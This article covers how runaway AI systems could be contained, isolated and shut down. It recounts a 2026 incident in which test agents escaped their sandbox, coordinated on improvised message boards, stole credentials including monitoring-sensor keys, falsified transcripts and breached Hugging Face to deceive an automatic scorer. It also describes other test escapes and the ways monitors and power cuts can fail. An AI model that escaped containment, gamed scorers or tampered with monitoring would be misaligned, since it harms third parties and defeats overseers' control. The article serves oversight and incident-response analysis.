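# Containing and Shutting Down a Runaway AI System, and the Case for Keeping the Measures Undisclosed

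## What it means to stop an AI system

A runaway AI system is one that keeps acting after its operators have lost the ability, or the knowledge they would need, to direct or stop it. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed many responses, from ending a program on a single computer to shutting down networks or electricity across whole countries, which would seriously harm the people who live there. Journalists and politicians tend to call any such measure prepared in advance a "kill switch", although the measures differ considerably in what they stop and who can use them. People also disagree about whether to keep the plans for these measures on computers that an AI could reach, and whether to publish them.

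### Weights, processes and agents

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. During training, software adjusts the strength of the connections between simple computing units until the network as a whole performs well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call these strengths weights in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with contributions from more than 100 experts. The finished weights are a file, which does nothing by itself, survives on a disk with the power off, and can be copied like any other file. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall those copies.

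A model file does nothing until a computer loads it onto specialised chips and carries out the calculations. Switching off the machine ends only this running program, which is called a process. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the campaigning website If Anyone Builds It, points out that the most powerful systems run in company data centres, so turning off a phone does not stop them. Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) that the strongest systems are spread across many machines, which means there is no single machine to switch off. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that the sites able to run a given system are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than those able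 to train it.

A model that only answers questions affects the world through the people who read the answers. An agent is a model that developers have set up to act by itself, using tools such as a web browser, a memory store and control of a computer. An agent needs credentials for much of what it does. These are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a person or program use an account or service. Credentials still work after the agent stops running. A password it created on Monday still opens the account on Tuesday, and a server it rented stays rented until somebody cancels it.

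### Loss of control

Policy researchers call the situation these measures address "loss of control", but they define it differently. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues at the research institute RAND, 2025) applies the term to situations where human oversight does not adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic. Bengio and colleagues define it as one or more general-purpose systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible.

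Suppose an agent evades its monitors inside a hospital network and a technician shuts it down an hour later at little expense. This could count as loss of control under RAND's definition, because oversight failed and the result might have been catastrophic. It would not count under the stricter definition, because regaining control was cheap. Colgan and colleagues use RAND's definition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a framework for responding to such events, uses the stricter one, which better suits the question of how to stop a system because it depends on how hard the system is to stop.

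Other definitions are even looser. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would cover any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that includes a chatbot that ignores a request to be brief. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the competing definitions, found no consensus, and warned that vague definitions could lead to false alarms. They rated 12 scenarios from the literature on severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), using economic damage as a rough proxy for both, and used the results to define three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction.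 Measures for stopping a runaway system apply mostly to bounded cases, because deviations hardly need them and a strict case would leave nobody to use them.

Loss of control differs from misuse and ordinary malfunction, though the boundaries are not sharp. Bengio and colleagues classify it as a malfunction, alongside everyday unreliability, and treat malicious use separately. In their account, loss of control would require a system much more capable than one that merely errs, and the system would have to use that capability to undermine oversight. Colgan and colleagues offer a more practical test. Misuse by a person and ordinary system failure both have an owner whom somebody can order to act, but with loss of control, such an order may achieve nothing.

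A human decision can lead to loss of control, as when someone deliberately releases a highly autonomous agent and can no longer call it back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes deliberate release under loss of control. It also includes a passive kind, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they are no longer in charge. Bengio and colleagues leave the passive kind out of their main analysis. A switch would be little help there anyway, because people have come to depend on leaving the system on.

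The likelihood of these scenarios remains disputed. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the systems of the time posed no immediate risk of losing control. In July, agents at OpenAI escaped their intended controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, found only weak plausibility for the full scenarios and took this as a reason to keep monitoring the capabilities that would make them possible. The July breach is compatible with that finding because it fell far short of a system that nobody can stop, but it does show that some elements of the full scenarios are no longer hypothetical.

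### Isolation, containment, shutdown, neutralisation, recovery

In everyday speech, "stopping" an AI can mean any of several results, each of which can occur without the others. Isolation cuts a running system off from networks, accounts and other machines. Containment is broader and means that the system can no longer act freely or spread, whether or not it is still running. Shutdown ends the computation, whether by software command, by action at the facility or by cutting power. Neutralisation means ensuring that no usable copy remains that could restart once people lift the containment. Recovery means repairing the damage, including any caused by the response.

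The sequence comes from ordinary computer security. Gruetzemacher maps it onto a guide from NIST, the US standards agency, whose stages were preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review of the incident. NIST had already replaced that edition with one that makes incident response part of general risk management (NIST, 2025). With AI, there is also a chance that the contained system will work against the people trying to remove it.

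An AI system can be shut down without being isolated or contained. For example, an agent might rent a server, copy its weights there and set up passwords for several accounts before an operator notices and kills the process. The agent is then shut down, and for the moment nothing is acting. It is not isolated, because the server is still online and the passwords still work. It is not really contained either, because the weights are still on the server, the machine is paid for, and the agent will resume as soon as a person or an automatic routine restarts the program.

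Now suppose the operator leaves the process running but cuts the server's network connection and revokes the passwords. If there is no other copy, the agent is contained even though it is still running.

Neutralisation requires more than either. The operator has to delete the weights, cancel the server, revoke every credential and establish that no other copy exists. The last task is by far the hardest because it means proving an absence. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system could leave dormant copies on scattered devices, and that lifting containment before neutralisation would bring back the original problem. According to Gruetzemacher, the only sure method is to leave some or all of the containment in place indefinitely, though replacing the affected networks and computers outright would come close. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would pay for either unless the damage was already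 close to existential.

Recovery in the example would mean going through each account the agent had used, undoing changes and restoring service. Gruetzemacher recommends bringing machines back in a restricted diagnostic mode until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

### What a running system depends on

Containment works by taking away something the system needs. Gruetzemacher lists five "survival dependencies", in rough order of how much collateral damage people would do by shutting them down:

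- data centres
- networks
- autonomous robots
- production, meaning the industry that makes things
- power generation and distribution

Gruetzemacher argues that an advanced system would need all five to function at global scale, but only some of them to survive in one region. Today an agent needs chips, a network connection and electricity, all of which human workers maintain. It would need robots and factories only if it had to repair its own machines and replace worn-out chips without those workers. For any near-term case, the list is therefore limited to data centres, networks and power.

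The list is also limited to physical things, which an agent in a data centre can use only while an account is open and the bill is paid. Credentials and money belong on the list too, and they are much easier to take away than a power grid. Another weakness of the approach, which Gruetzemacher concedes, is that responders may not know which machines the system is using. They might then have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately, which would cause most of the collateral damage.

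### A ladder of responses

Colgan and colleagues, who are political scientists and AI governance researchers, arrange the possible responses as a ladder of six steps, from watching the system to cutting its electricity. They consider what authorities in the United States could do at home, so the ladder leaves out international action.

| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
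| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the company deploying the system | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary disconnection from the network; revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
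| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised; a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled disconnection from the network | Internet carriers, exchange points, owners of shared data centres | Many private parties control the routes, one missed route is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

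Cutting power comes last because it is the least precise and most expensive of the six steps. As the steps escalate, responsibility also moves from developers, who know the system and can act within minutes if they choose to, to utilities, which know nothing about the software and have other customers to consider. Problems have already appeared with the first two steps. According to Colgan and colleagues, agents in testing have shown signs of being able to get around monitoring, and agents have acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators.

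Colgan and colleagues argue that the six lines of defence are not independent. They give four reasons why the earlier steps might not work: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or nobody can agree quickly enough that control is gone. A capable system could cause every one of these by deceiving or coercing the people in charge or by feeding them false readings, so the defences would tend to fail together. If each defence worked only half the time and independently of the rest, all six would fail together less than 2% of the time. That calculation is worthless for a capable system, though it may be roughly right for a clumsy one.

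Colgan and colleagues' own example falls between those extremes. A mid-sized firm licenses a developer's unpublished weights, retrains the model for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on leased machines in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. Monitoring fails because falsified logs show the firm nothing wrong. The agent has also created further credentials under the firm's own billing relationship, and nobody can revoke them all because there is no complete list. Step 3 fails too, because the original developer has a licence agreement but no operational control over the retrained agent or its hardware. The remaining options are to act at the data centre, then the network, then the grid. Colgan and colleagues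 chose a case of this size because officials might simply disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency, but would probably feel bound by them here.

The ladder assumes an agent that cannot quickly set itself up somewhere else. Colgan and colleagues say so in a footnote, and add that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. If an agent can move faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown, the shutdown is unlikely to work.

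The ladder also has a gap at the top, because none of its six steps neutralises a system as defined above. Steps 2 and 5 isolate the system, and steps 3, 4 and 6 shut it down. Cutting a data centre's electricity leaves the weights on its disks, and they will still be there when the power comes back.

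## Isolating a system inside the developer's own network

A developer that sees one of its agents misbehaving can, without asking anyone outside the company, pause the agent, revoke its credentials, cut its machines off from the network, and stop the model everywhere the company runs it. These measures roughly match the second and third steps of Colgan and colleagues' ladder. They work only while the developer controls the computers that run the model, and they work well only if it knows which accounts, machines and copies are involved. In July 2026 OpenAI controlled the computers but had a very incomplete idea of what its agents were doing with them.

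### What each measure needs

An agent works in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. Staff pause the agent by stopping that software. They lose nothing by pausing it, and they can let it continue if the alarm turns out to be false. Pausing quickly requires someone on duty with the authority to do it, and a control that reaches every running copy, of which there may be a great many. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the OpenAI tests behind the July incident launched tens of thousands of agents.

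The developer can immediately revoke the credentials it gave the agent. But the agent may also have created others or obtained some that belong to other people. The developer often can't cancel other people's credentials, so it has to find out whose they are and contact the owners. Many computer systems also issue credentials with a master key, and an agent that has copied this key can keep producing valid credentials after staff cancel the old ones. Replacing the key solves the problem but locks out legitimate users until they receive new credentials.

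Cutting network access requires knowing the routes out. Machines in a data centre share services, and some of those services can reach the internet, so an agent without internet access may still have an indirect path to it. OpenAI drew this lesson in its technical report of August 2026. Its test machines had no direct internet access, but this restriction proved insufficient.

Stopping the model has the widest effect. An agent may act on machines anywhere, but the model that controls it runs on the developer's chips. If no copy has left the company, stopping the model there cuts off every agent that relies on it, including any that have broken into other networks. The developer needs a list of everywhere the model runs, which can include tests, training runs and staff tools as well as the service customers use. The list should also cover checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved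 at intervals during training.

Isolation depends on an inventory of what the agent can use, and the inventory a company keeps in normal times will lack whatever the agent has added. Early on July 20, OpenAI's responders shut down six programs that its agents had launched, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and disabled 311 file stores that the agents had used for messages.

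### The breach of Hugging Face

The July incident began with ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Most of the activity came from an OpenAI research model that the company never intended to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells with safeguards. OpenAI ran both models without those safeguards to measure their full ability. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but agents got out of the test environment, exchanged information on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face.

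Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the agents' behaviour for the research organisation METR, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Nothing in this account suggests that they were trying to avoid being switched off, so the incident was a fairly easy test of OpenAI's ability to stop them.

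The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator rights over a shared internal service | On-call staff traced an alert to the test and decided not to stop it |
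| July 4–6 | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service |
| July 7–8 | Regained internet access | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| July 9 | Broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company | |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face announced that it had found and contained an intrusion; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
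| July 19 | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster | An alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| July 20–21 | | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach, told Hugging Face and went public |

Nine days passed between the first break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, attributes the delay to inadequate monitoring, which never alerted the researchers running the test. By the time OpenAI noticed, the threat was over and the FBI knew about it, according to the Reuters account in CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*.

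OpenAI had earlier chances to act. On June 27 the on-call staff knew that agents were using an internal service as a message board and as a way to move through the network, but they advised that the test could continue. OpenAI has since conceded that some of the early signals should have triggered a faster response.

The July 5 response is more instructive because OpenAI used some of the measures described above. It took the compromised service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, removed a shared credential from new tests and blocked the routes it knew the agents had used. The tests resumed on July 7. Within about a day, agents were back on the internet by another route, and by the evening of July 8 they had a new message board. OpenAI had repaired the service, but the agents it returned to the service had the same habits. The people leading the repair did not realize how significant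 the earlier message board was, although colleagues had seen activity on it in May. If they had, they might have paused the model as well as fixing the software.

### Detection and containment at Hugging Face

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, using a monitoring system that relies on AI to pick out real threats from the daily mass of security alerts. It then closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and informed law enforcement. Its detection was not especially quick. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later timeline, reports that the attack lasted four and a half days and that alerts went off during that time without anyone escalating them. Much of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert pages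 somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face needed AI models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands. Most of the agents' actions had achieved nothing (Fortune, 2026), but investigators still had to sort through them to find the ones that had worked. The commercial models the company tried first unexpectedly refused, because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. It advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

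Hugging Face could remove the agents from its network but could not shut them down. On July 16 it still did not know which model was behind the attack, let alone who was running it. OpenAI could have shut the agents down at any time but did not know they were attacking anyone. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside company, which connected the two companies' investigations. Hugging Face recognised some of the credentials as ones it had already replaced after the break-in.

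It is also unclear how much Hugging Face did to end the attack. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Activity on the message board fell sharply towards the end of July 13. The attack may already have been fading when the defenders acted.

### Stopping the models

After the alert of July 19, OpenAI took all four measures. It stopped the ExploitGym runs and blocked new ones. It removed the accounts that the agents had created. It temporarily blocked all outbound network access from its research test environments and removed the shared service from them. By July 23, staff had reported shutting down every workload that used models from the research model's family, and the company had locked the weights. Two days later, it halted all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

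On July 29, ten days after the alert, OpenAI found another checkpoint from the same family still running, with little traffic. It took that long even though OpenAI owned or rented every machine it needed to search and had the whole company working on the response. The technical report describes tools, then still in development, that would let responders find and halt tests across the company by type of task, agent or workload. These tools would have shortened the search, provided every workload had been labelled correctly.

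The agents also left stolen key material in storage, and stopping them would not have removed it. On July 19, in a separate test, a different OpenAI model found this material and used it to issue itself a new administrator credential. Responders therefore have to search storage for stolen secrets as well as cancel accounts.

Most of what is known about this response comes from OpenAI. The company set the terms of the outside investigation, which excluded the compromise of its own infrastructure and its handling of the incident. In September, Fortune (2026) reported on another episode, in which OpenAI's agents had run a message board on a German wiki. Researchers took the evidence as a sign that employees had probably noticed the agents and shut them down. OpenAI had apparently not disclosed the episode. If the researchers are right, the company had stopped runaway agents at least one other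 time, and the public record of how well isolation works is missing a case.

### Incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations in three incidents, the earliest in April. Anthropic began the review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and notified the three organisations on July 27. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

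The models reached the internet through a connection that Irregular, the company that ran the tests, had left open by mistake. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that there was no connection. An accurate inventory of network connections would have revealed the problem before the tests began. Irregular also misconfigured a test environment for OpenAI, whose models reached the internet from it.

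In one of the three incidents, Claude published a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The package stayed up for about an hour before the registry's own security software removed it. Anthropic learned about the incident only from the later review. By then, Anthropic could stop its tests and warn the affected company, but it could not undo the downloads.

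The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered that the target might be real but convinced itself otherwise. A newer research model concluded that it had reached a real company's system and stopped without any human intervention, but it had already compromised the system by then. Anthropic cautions against reading a trend into three isolated incidents.

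Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Meta and Anthropic both said, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Including OpenAI, three large developers have now had test environments that failed to contain their models.

### Faster alarms

OpenAI's main remedy is to monitor what its models write while they work. These models usually write out their reasoning in a chain of thought, which a second program can scan for signs of trouble. OpenAI had such monitors before July but had not applied them to the tests in question. It now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing.

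OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets out a new procedure for responding to the monitors' alerts, which go to researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects the recipients to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It also aims to notify them within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something. The company is working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds, and it eventually wants shutdown to be fully autonomous in severe cases.

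The July 19 alert came at 12:03 UTC, just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco. At 14:43 agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. By 16:48 they had created a new administrator account. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. If both half-hour limits had applied and staff had kept to them, the pause would have come shortly after 13:00, before the agents read the secrets.

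The credentials for the monitoring sensors are the most worrying item in that list. Colgan and colleagues warned that a system might turn a developer's monitoring against it, and access to these credentials could be a first step. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed reached the logs its monitors see, and that the agents were mostly trying to mislead the automatic scorer. Even so, a developer has good reason to keep its monitoring logs where the agents cannot write to them.

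OpenAI claims its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate afterwards, and for its review it had used what it knew about the incident to tune the monitors to catch this kind of behaviour. An unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour would be harder to catch. A warning more than a day before the breach might also have come too late to protect the application at Modal, which the agents had broken into on July 9, nearly two days before they got into Hugging Face.

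The procedure also changes what happens when staff are unsure. On June 27, staff could let the test continue without proving that the alert was harmless. The new rule would have required that proof, which they could not have given because the alert was correct. However, the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and in August OpenAI was still working out which kinds of behaviour should count. It also relies on people not to dismiss true alarms as false. In a related area, Anthropic's reviewers sometimes rejected correct warnings about faulty training environments, which then stayed in use longer than they should have.

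Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor that checks internal cybersecurity tests for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and then alerts a person. Anthropic can let software act first because a false alarm interrupts only a single test run. Pausing a whole series of tests, as OpenAI's responders may have to, disrupts more work, so some human judgement is easier to justify there.

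Anthropic had also been relying largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default, to verify before each test that the environment is closed, and to keep the keys for using the model outside that environment. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers who studied the OpenAI incident doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents. If they are right, developers will still need a quick way to stop an agent that has got out.

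Some tests may still need a live internet connection. When outside testers run such tests on unreleased models, Anthropic plans to work out with them whether it can reliably detect and halt a run in which the model exceeds its permitted scope. Cutting off internet access in the other tests makes a fast alarm less important, because a misbehaving agent has fewer places to go. It also makes the tests less realistic, a trade-off that Anthropic had asked other developers to discuss in July.

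### What late detection costs

If OpenAI had stopped the test on June 27, it would have lost some results and had one internal service to clean up. By late July, it was rebuilding a computing cluster and its attached databases and storage. Agents had run their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents had gone from one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours, so even one night's delay added a lot to the repairs.

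OpenAI also paused part of the training of its latest models while it strengthened its security, and at the end of August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. The Alabama attorney general's office had sent the company a subpoena. A false alarm that interrupts a test for an afternoon is minor compared with all this, which is a strong argument for pausing early when the developer can easily resume the agent's work.

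Once OpenAI decided to act, owning the hardware meant it could stop its models without a court order or another company's permission. It could also secure the weights, which an outsider could not do by cutting the power. It moved the affected checkpoints into restricted storage, deleted the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the keys that protected them. This comes close to neutralisation, although the company kept the weights. It was possible because every copy OpenAI reported finding was on its own systems.

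OpenAI had much less control over what its agents had done elsewhere. It could not rebuild Hugging Face's servers or cancel Hugging Face's credentials, and it had to arrange the removal of files the agents had left in an account with another company. Late detection increases the share of damage outside the developer's network, since the agents have more time to reach systems the developer does not run.

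The July response also left the most disruptive of the four measures largely untested. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype with no customers, so OpenAI could stop it everywhere without interrupting a service, and the company reported no effect on the availability of its products. Withdrawing a model that businesses and hospitals use every day would be a much harder decision, and staff would have to make it with the same kind of incomplete evidence the on-call team had on June 27.

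## Cutting power to a data centre

OpenAI could stop its models in July because it controlled the machines they ran on. If someone else controls the machines, they may refuse to act, be unreachable, or not believe that anything is wrong. The authorities could then try to cut the electricity. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, who thinks a cut-off switch is "probably technically trivial" at a single site, where someone can unplug a cable. Vermeer considers a worldwide one almost impossible.

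Unplugging a cable requires someone in the building. Officials outside might instead ask the electric utility to cut the power, but the utility controls only the supply to the site. The data centre's owner has installed batteries and generators to keep the computers running if that supply fails.

### The emergency in which a power cut would help

Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful in what they call a middle-range scenario, where a moderately dangerous system runs on hardware that people can identify. If the system is weaker, the developer or cloud provider can revoke credentials or stop the model at far lower cost. A much stronger system would probably be running in many places, so cutting power to one building would not stop it.

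The example is the agent described earlier, which breaks into a few hundred organisations from leased machines. Its original developer cannot stop it, and it adapts faster than the defenders can respond, but it runs in an ordinary building with an electricity supply.

The example works only if nobody stops the agent from inside, which is a strong assumption because the firm that leases the machines could switch them off itself. The firm suspects nothing because the agent has falsified its logs, but a call from the FBI might change its mind within the hour. Officials would need a court order or a power cut only if the firm refused. It could easily refuse, perhaps because its own records contradicted the FBI's or because it stood to lose money. Vermeer told Hall that firms have incentives not to use a kill switch even when one is trivial to build, since a shutdown disrupts their operations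 and puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

Colgan and colleagues identify five failure modes that could undermine an order to cut the power, including difficulty finding the machines, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties.

### Finding the machines and their operator

Investigators would probably start with the victims. A hospital's logs may show the network address an intrusion came from, but attackers often send their traffic through machines they have already taken over, so the address may only lead to another victim.

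The software that carries out an agent's actions can run in one data centre while the model that chooses them runs in another. Cutting power to the first would interrupt the attack only until the software restarted elsewhere, so investigators have to trace the connection back to the chips that run the model. This may involve a cloud company, a firm that rents from it and the owner of the building, each of which may want legal papers before handing over its records. In the middle-range scenario, officials can identify this hardware, though perhaps not in time.

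Once officials have an address, their best option is to call the operator. In a shared data centre, one company runs the building and provides power, cooling and security, while its customers run their own computers. The operator's staff can switch off one customer's equipment and leave the rest on, whereas a utility that disconnects the building cuts off every customer in it. The staff can also cut the power downstream of the batteries and generators, so that the backup supply doesn't keep the computers running.

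| Where the power stops | Who can stop it | What can keep the computers running |
|---|---|---|
| The utility's line or substation | Utility, grid operator | Batteries, then generators |
| Fuel deliveries | Fuel supplier, or police at the gate | Fuel already in the tanks |
| Electrical panels inside the building | Data-centre staff | Batteries in individual racks, briefly, at sites that have them |
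| The plug of a single machine | Data-centre staff, or the firm that leases it | Nothing, for that machine |

The operator may hesitate because it sells continuous power, and officials would be asking it to cut off a paying customer on an outsider's word. Its own tools may also fail. Colgan and colleagues warn that an agent might compromise the computer systems used to carry out a shutdown order. A manual switch avoids this problem, as long as the staff know which machines it feeds.

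### Batteries and generators

If the operator does not act, the utility can disconnect the site from the grid. Grid faults regularly have the same effect, so engineers know quite well what happens next. *Incident Review*, published in January 2025 by NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, describes the equipment. An uninterruptible power supply takes over as soon as the grid voltage falters. Some data centres use large units that each support 2 to 5 megawatts of equipment, while others put units of 3 or 4 kilowatts in individual racks of computers. Their batteries last only until the voltage recovers or a generator starts. A third design uses a heavy spinning flywheel to supply power while a diesel engine starts.

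This equipment responds to voltage, so it would react to a power cut ordered by a government just as it reacts to a disturbance caused by lightning. Some sites also count disturbances and switch to backup power when they reach a limit, which NERC found is typically three within a minute. The site then stays on backup power until staff reconnect it by hand.

Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Virginia, which has an exceptional concentration of data centres, has had several such events. On July 10, 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a transmission line. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line, causing six voltage dips over 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand left the grid, all of it disconnected by the data centres'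 own controls, and about 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* puts the number of data centres at 60 and describes the event as a near miss, but NERC concluded in its review that neither voltage nor frequency rose far enough to threaten the grid.

A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, after a mechanical failure put another Virginia line out of service. Demand fell by almost 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of the total supplied by PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the surrounding region. The first data centres to disconnect caused a jump in voltage that made others disconnect too. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes. It also listed a sudden transfer of about 1,500 megawatts in February 2025.

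In the 2024 and 2026 events, the data centres disconnected from a grid that could still have supplied them. A substation fire in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025 is a better guide to a deliberate power cut, because it knocked out the substation that fed data centres there. Those data centres used backup power for "several days", according to Virginia's environmental regulator, as cited by the local news site The BayNet. Royal Examiner's *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Centers' Polluting Generators* quotes a local campaigner who compared the generator noise to planes landing constantly for more than 24 hours.

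The same events suggest that cutting off one site would not endanger the grid. A 30-megawatt data centre draws less than 1% of the load that PJM lost in July 2026, and a utility that plans the disconnection can reduce generation to match. Cutting off dozens of large sites without warning would be riskier, because voltage and frequency rise when demand suddenly falls. Operators would also have to reconnect the sites gradually.

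### How long the fuel lasts

A site's running time on generators is its usable fuel divided by the fuel it burns each hour. A hypothetical data centre draws 30 megawatts, including cooling, and has 360,000 litres of diesel in its tanks. A litre of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours, and a large generator turns roughly 40% of that into electricity, so each litre yields about 4 kilowatt-hours.

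- Fuel burned: 30,000 kilowatt-hours per hour ÷ 4 kilowatt-hours per litre = 7,500 litres per hour
- Running time: 360,000 litres ÷ 7,500 litres per hour = 48 hours

A road tanker carrying 30,000 litres would add four hours, so six deliveries a day would keep the site running until a generator broke down. Tank sizes vary, but the Loudoun outage shows that running for days is realistic, at least when nobody stops the deliveries.

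The fuel lasts longer if less of the site is running. At 3 megawatts, the same tanks would last about 20 days, or somewhat less because generators are inefficient at low load. The agent in the example uses only some of the machines in a shared building, so if the staff switched off the other customers' machines to save fuel, the agent could run for longer.

Two days is a long time for an agent that works as quickly as the ones that broke into Hugging Face. Police could turn the fuel tankers away, but the data centre would still have the fuel already in its tanks.

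Backup power matters much less if the agent has no network connection. If responders cut the data cables first, the agent could run on generators for days but couldn't attack anyone or copy itself to another site. Vermeer told Hall that cutting the network connection may be enough even without a power cut. But a large data centre may have links from several carriers, and a single missed link would leave the agent a way out. Cutting the power first is worse, because an agent that can read the building's monitoring systems would know something was wrong while it still had time to react.

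### What a power cut leaves behind

When the last source of power fails, the computation stops immediately. A running model's weights are in the chips' working memory, which holds data only while it has power, so that copy is lost along with whatever the agent was doing.

The copy on the disks survives a power cut because disks don't need power to hold their contents. A magnetic disk stores data in the direction of tiny magnetised regions, and a solid-state drive stores it as trapped electric charge. The disks may also contain the agent's notes, the passwords it has stolen and any programs it has written.

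Restoring power can restart the agent. Operators often configure servers to turn on automatically after an outage and launch their usual programs, which may include the agent. It would lose only unsaved data. To prevent a restart, responders would have to keep the site off the network and find the right drives in a building full of other customers' equipment before the power came back, while those customers pressed the operator to restore service.

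A sudden cut also destroys evidence. Working memory can contain encryption keys and traces of recent actions that investigators need to work out where else the agent has been. Staff could copy this memory before cutting power, but the agent would keep running while they did. If they have already isolated the machines, the delay is probably worth it.

### Who could lawfully order it

According to Colgan and colleagues, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut a system's power quickly enough. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the people who wrote the grid's rules did not anticipate having to disconnect an industrial facility urgently. They also had no reason to imagine that activity inside one building could suddenly endanger people thousands of miles away.

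If the companies involved do not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route and grid disconnection "at best a weak backstop". Unlike a utility, a court can order the operator to switch off particular machines at a point beyond the generators. But Heatmap reports that the court process could take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere. A judge would also want evidence that one firm's machines were causing the harm, and the firm in the example could produce logs that the agent had falsified to show nothing wrong.

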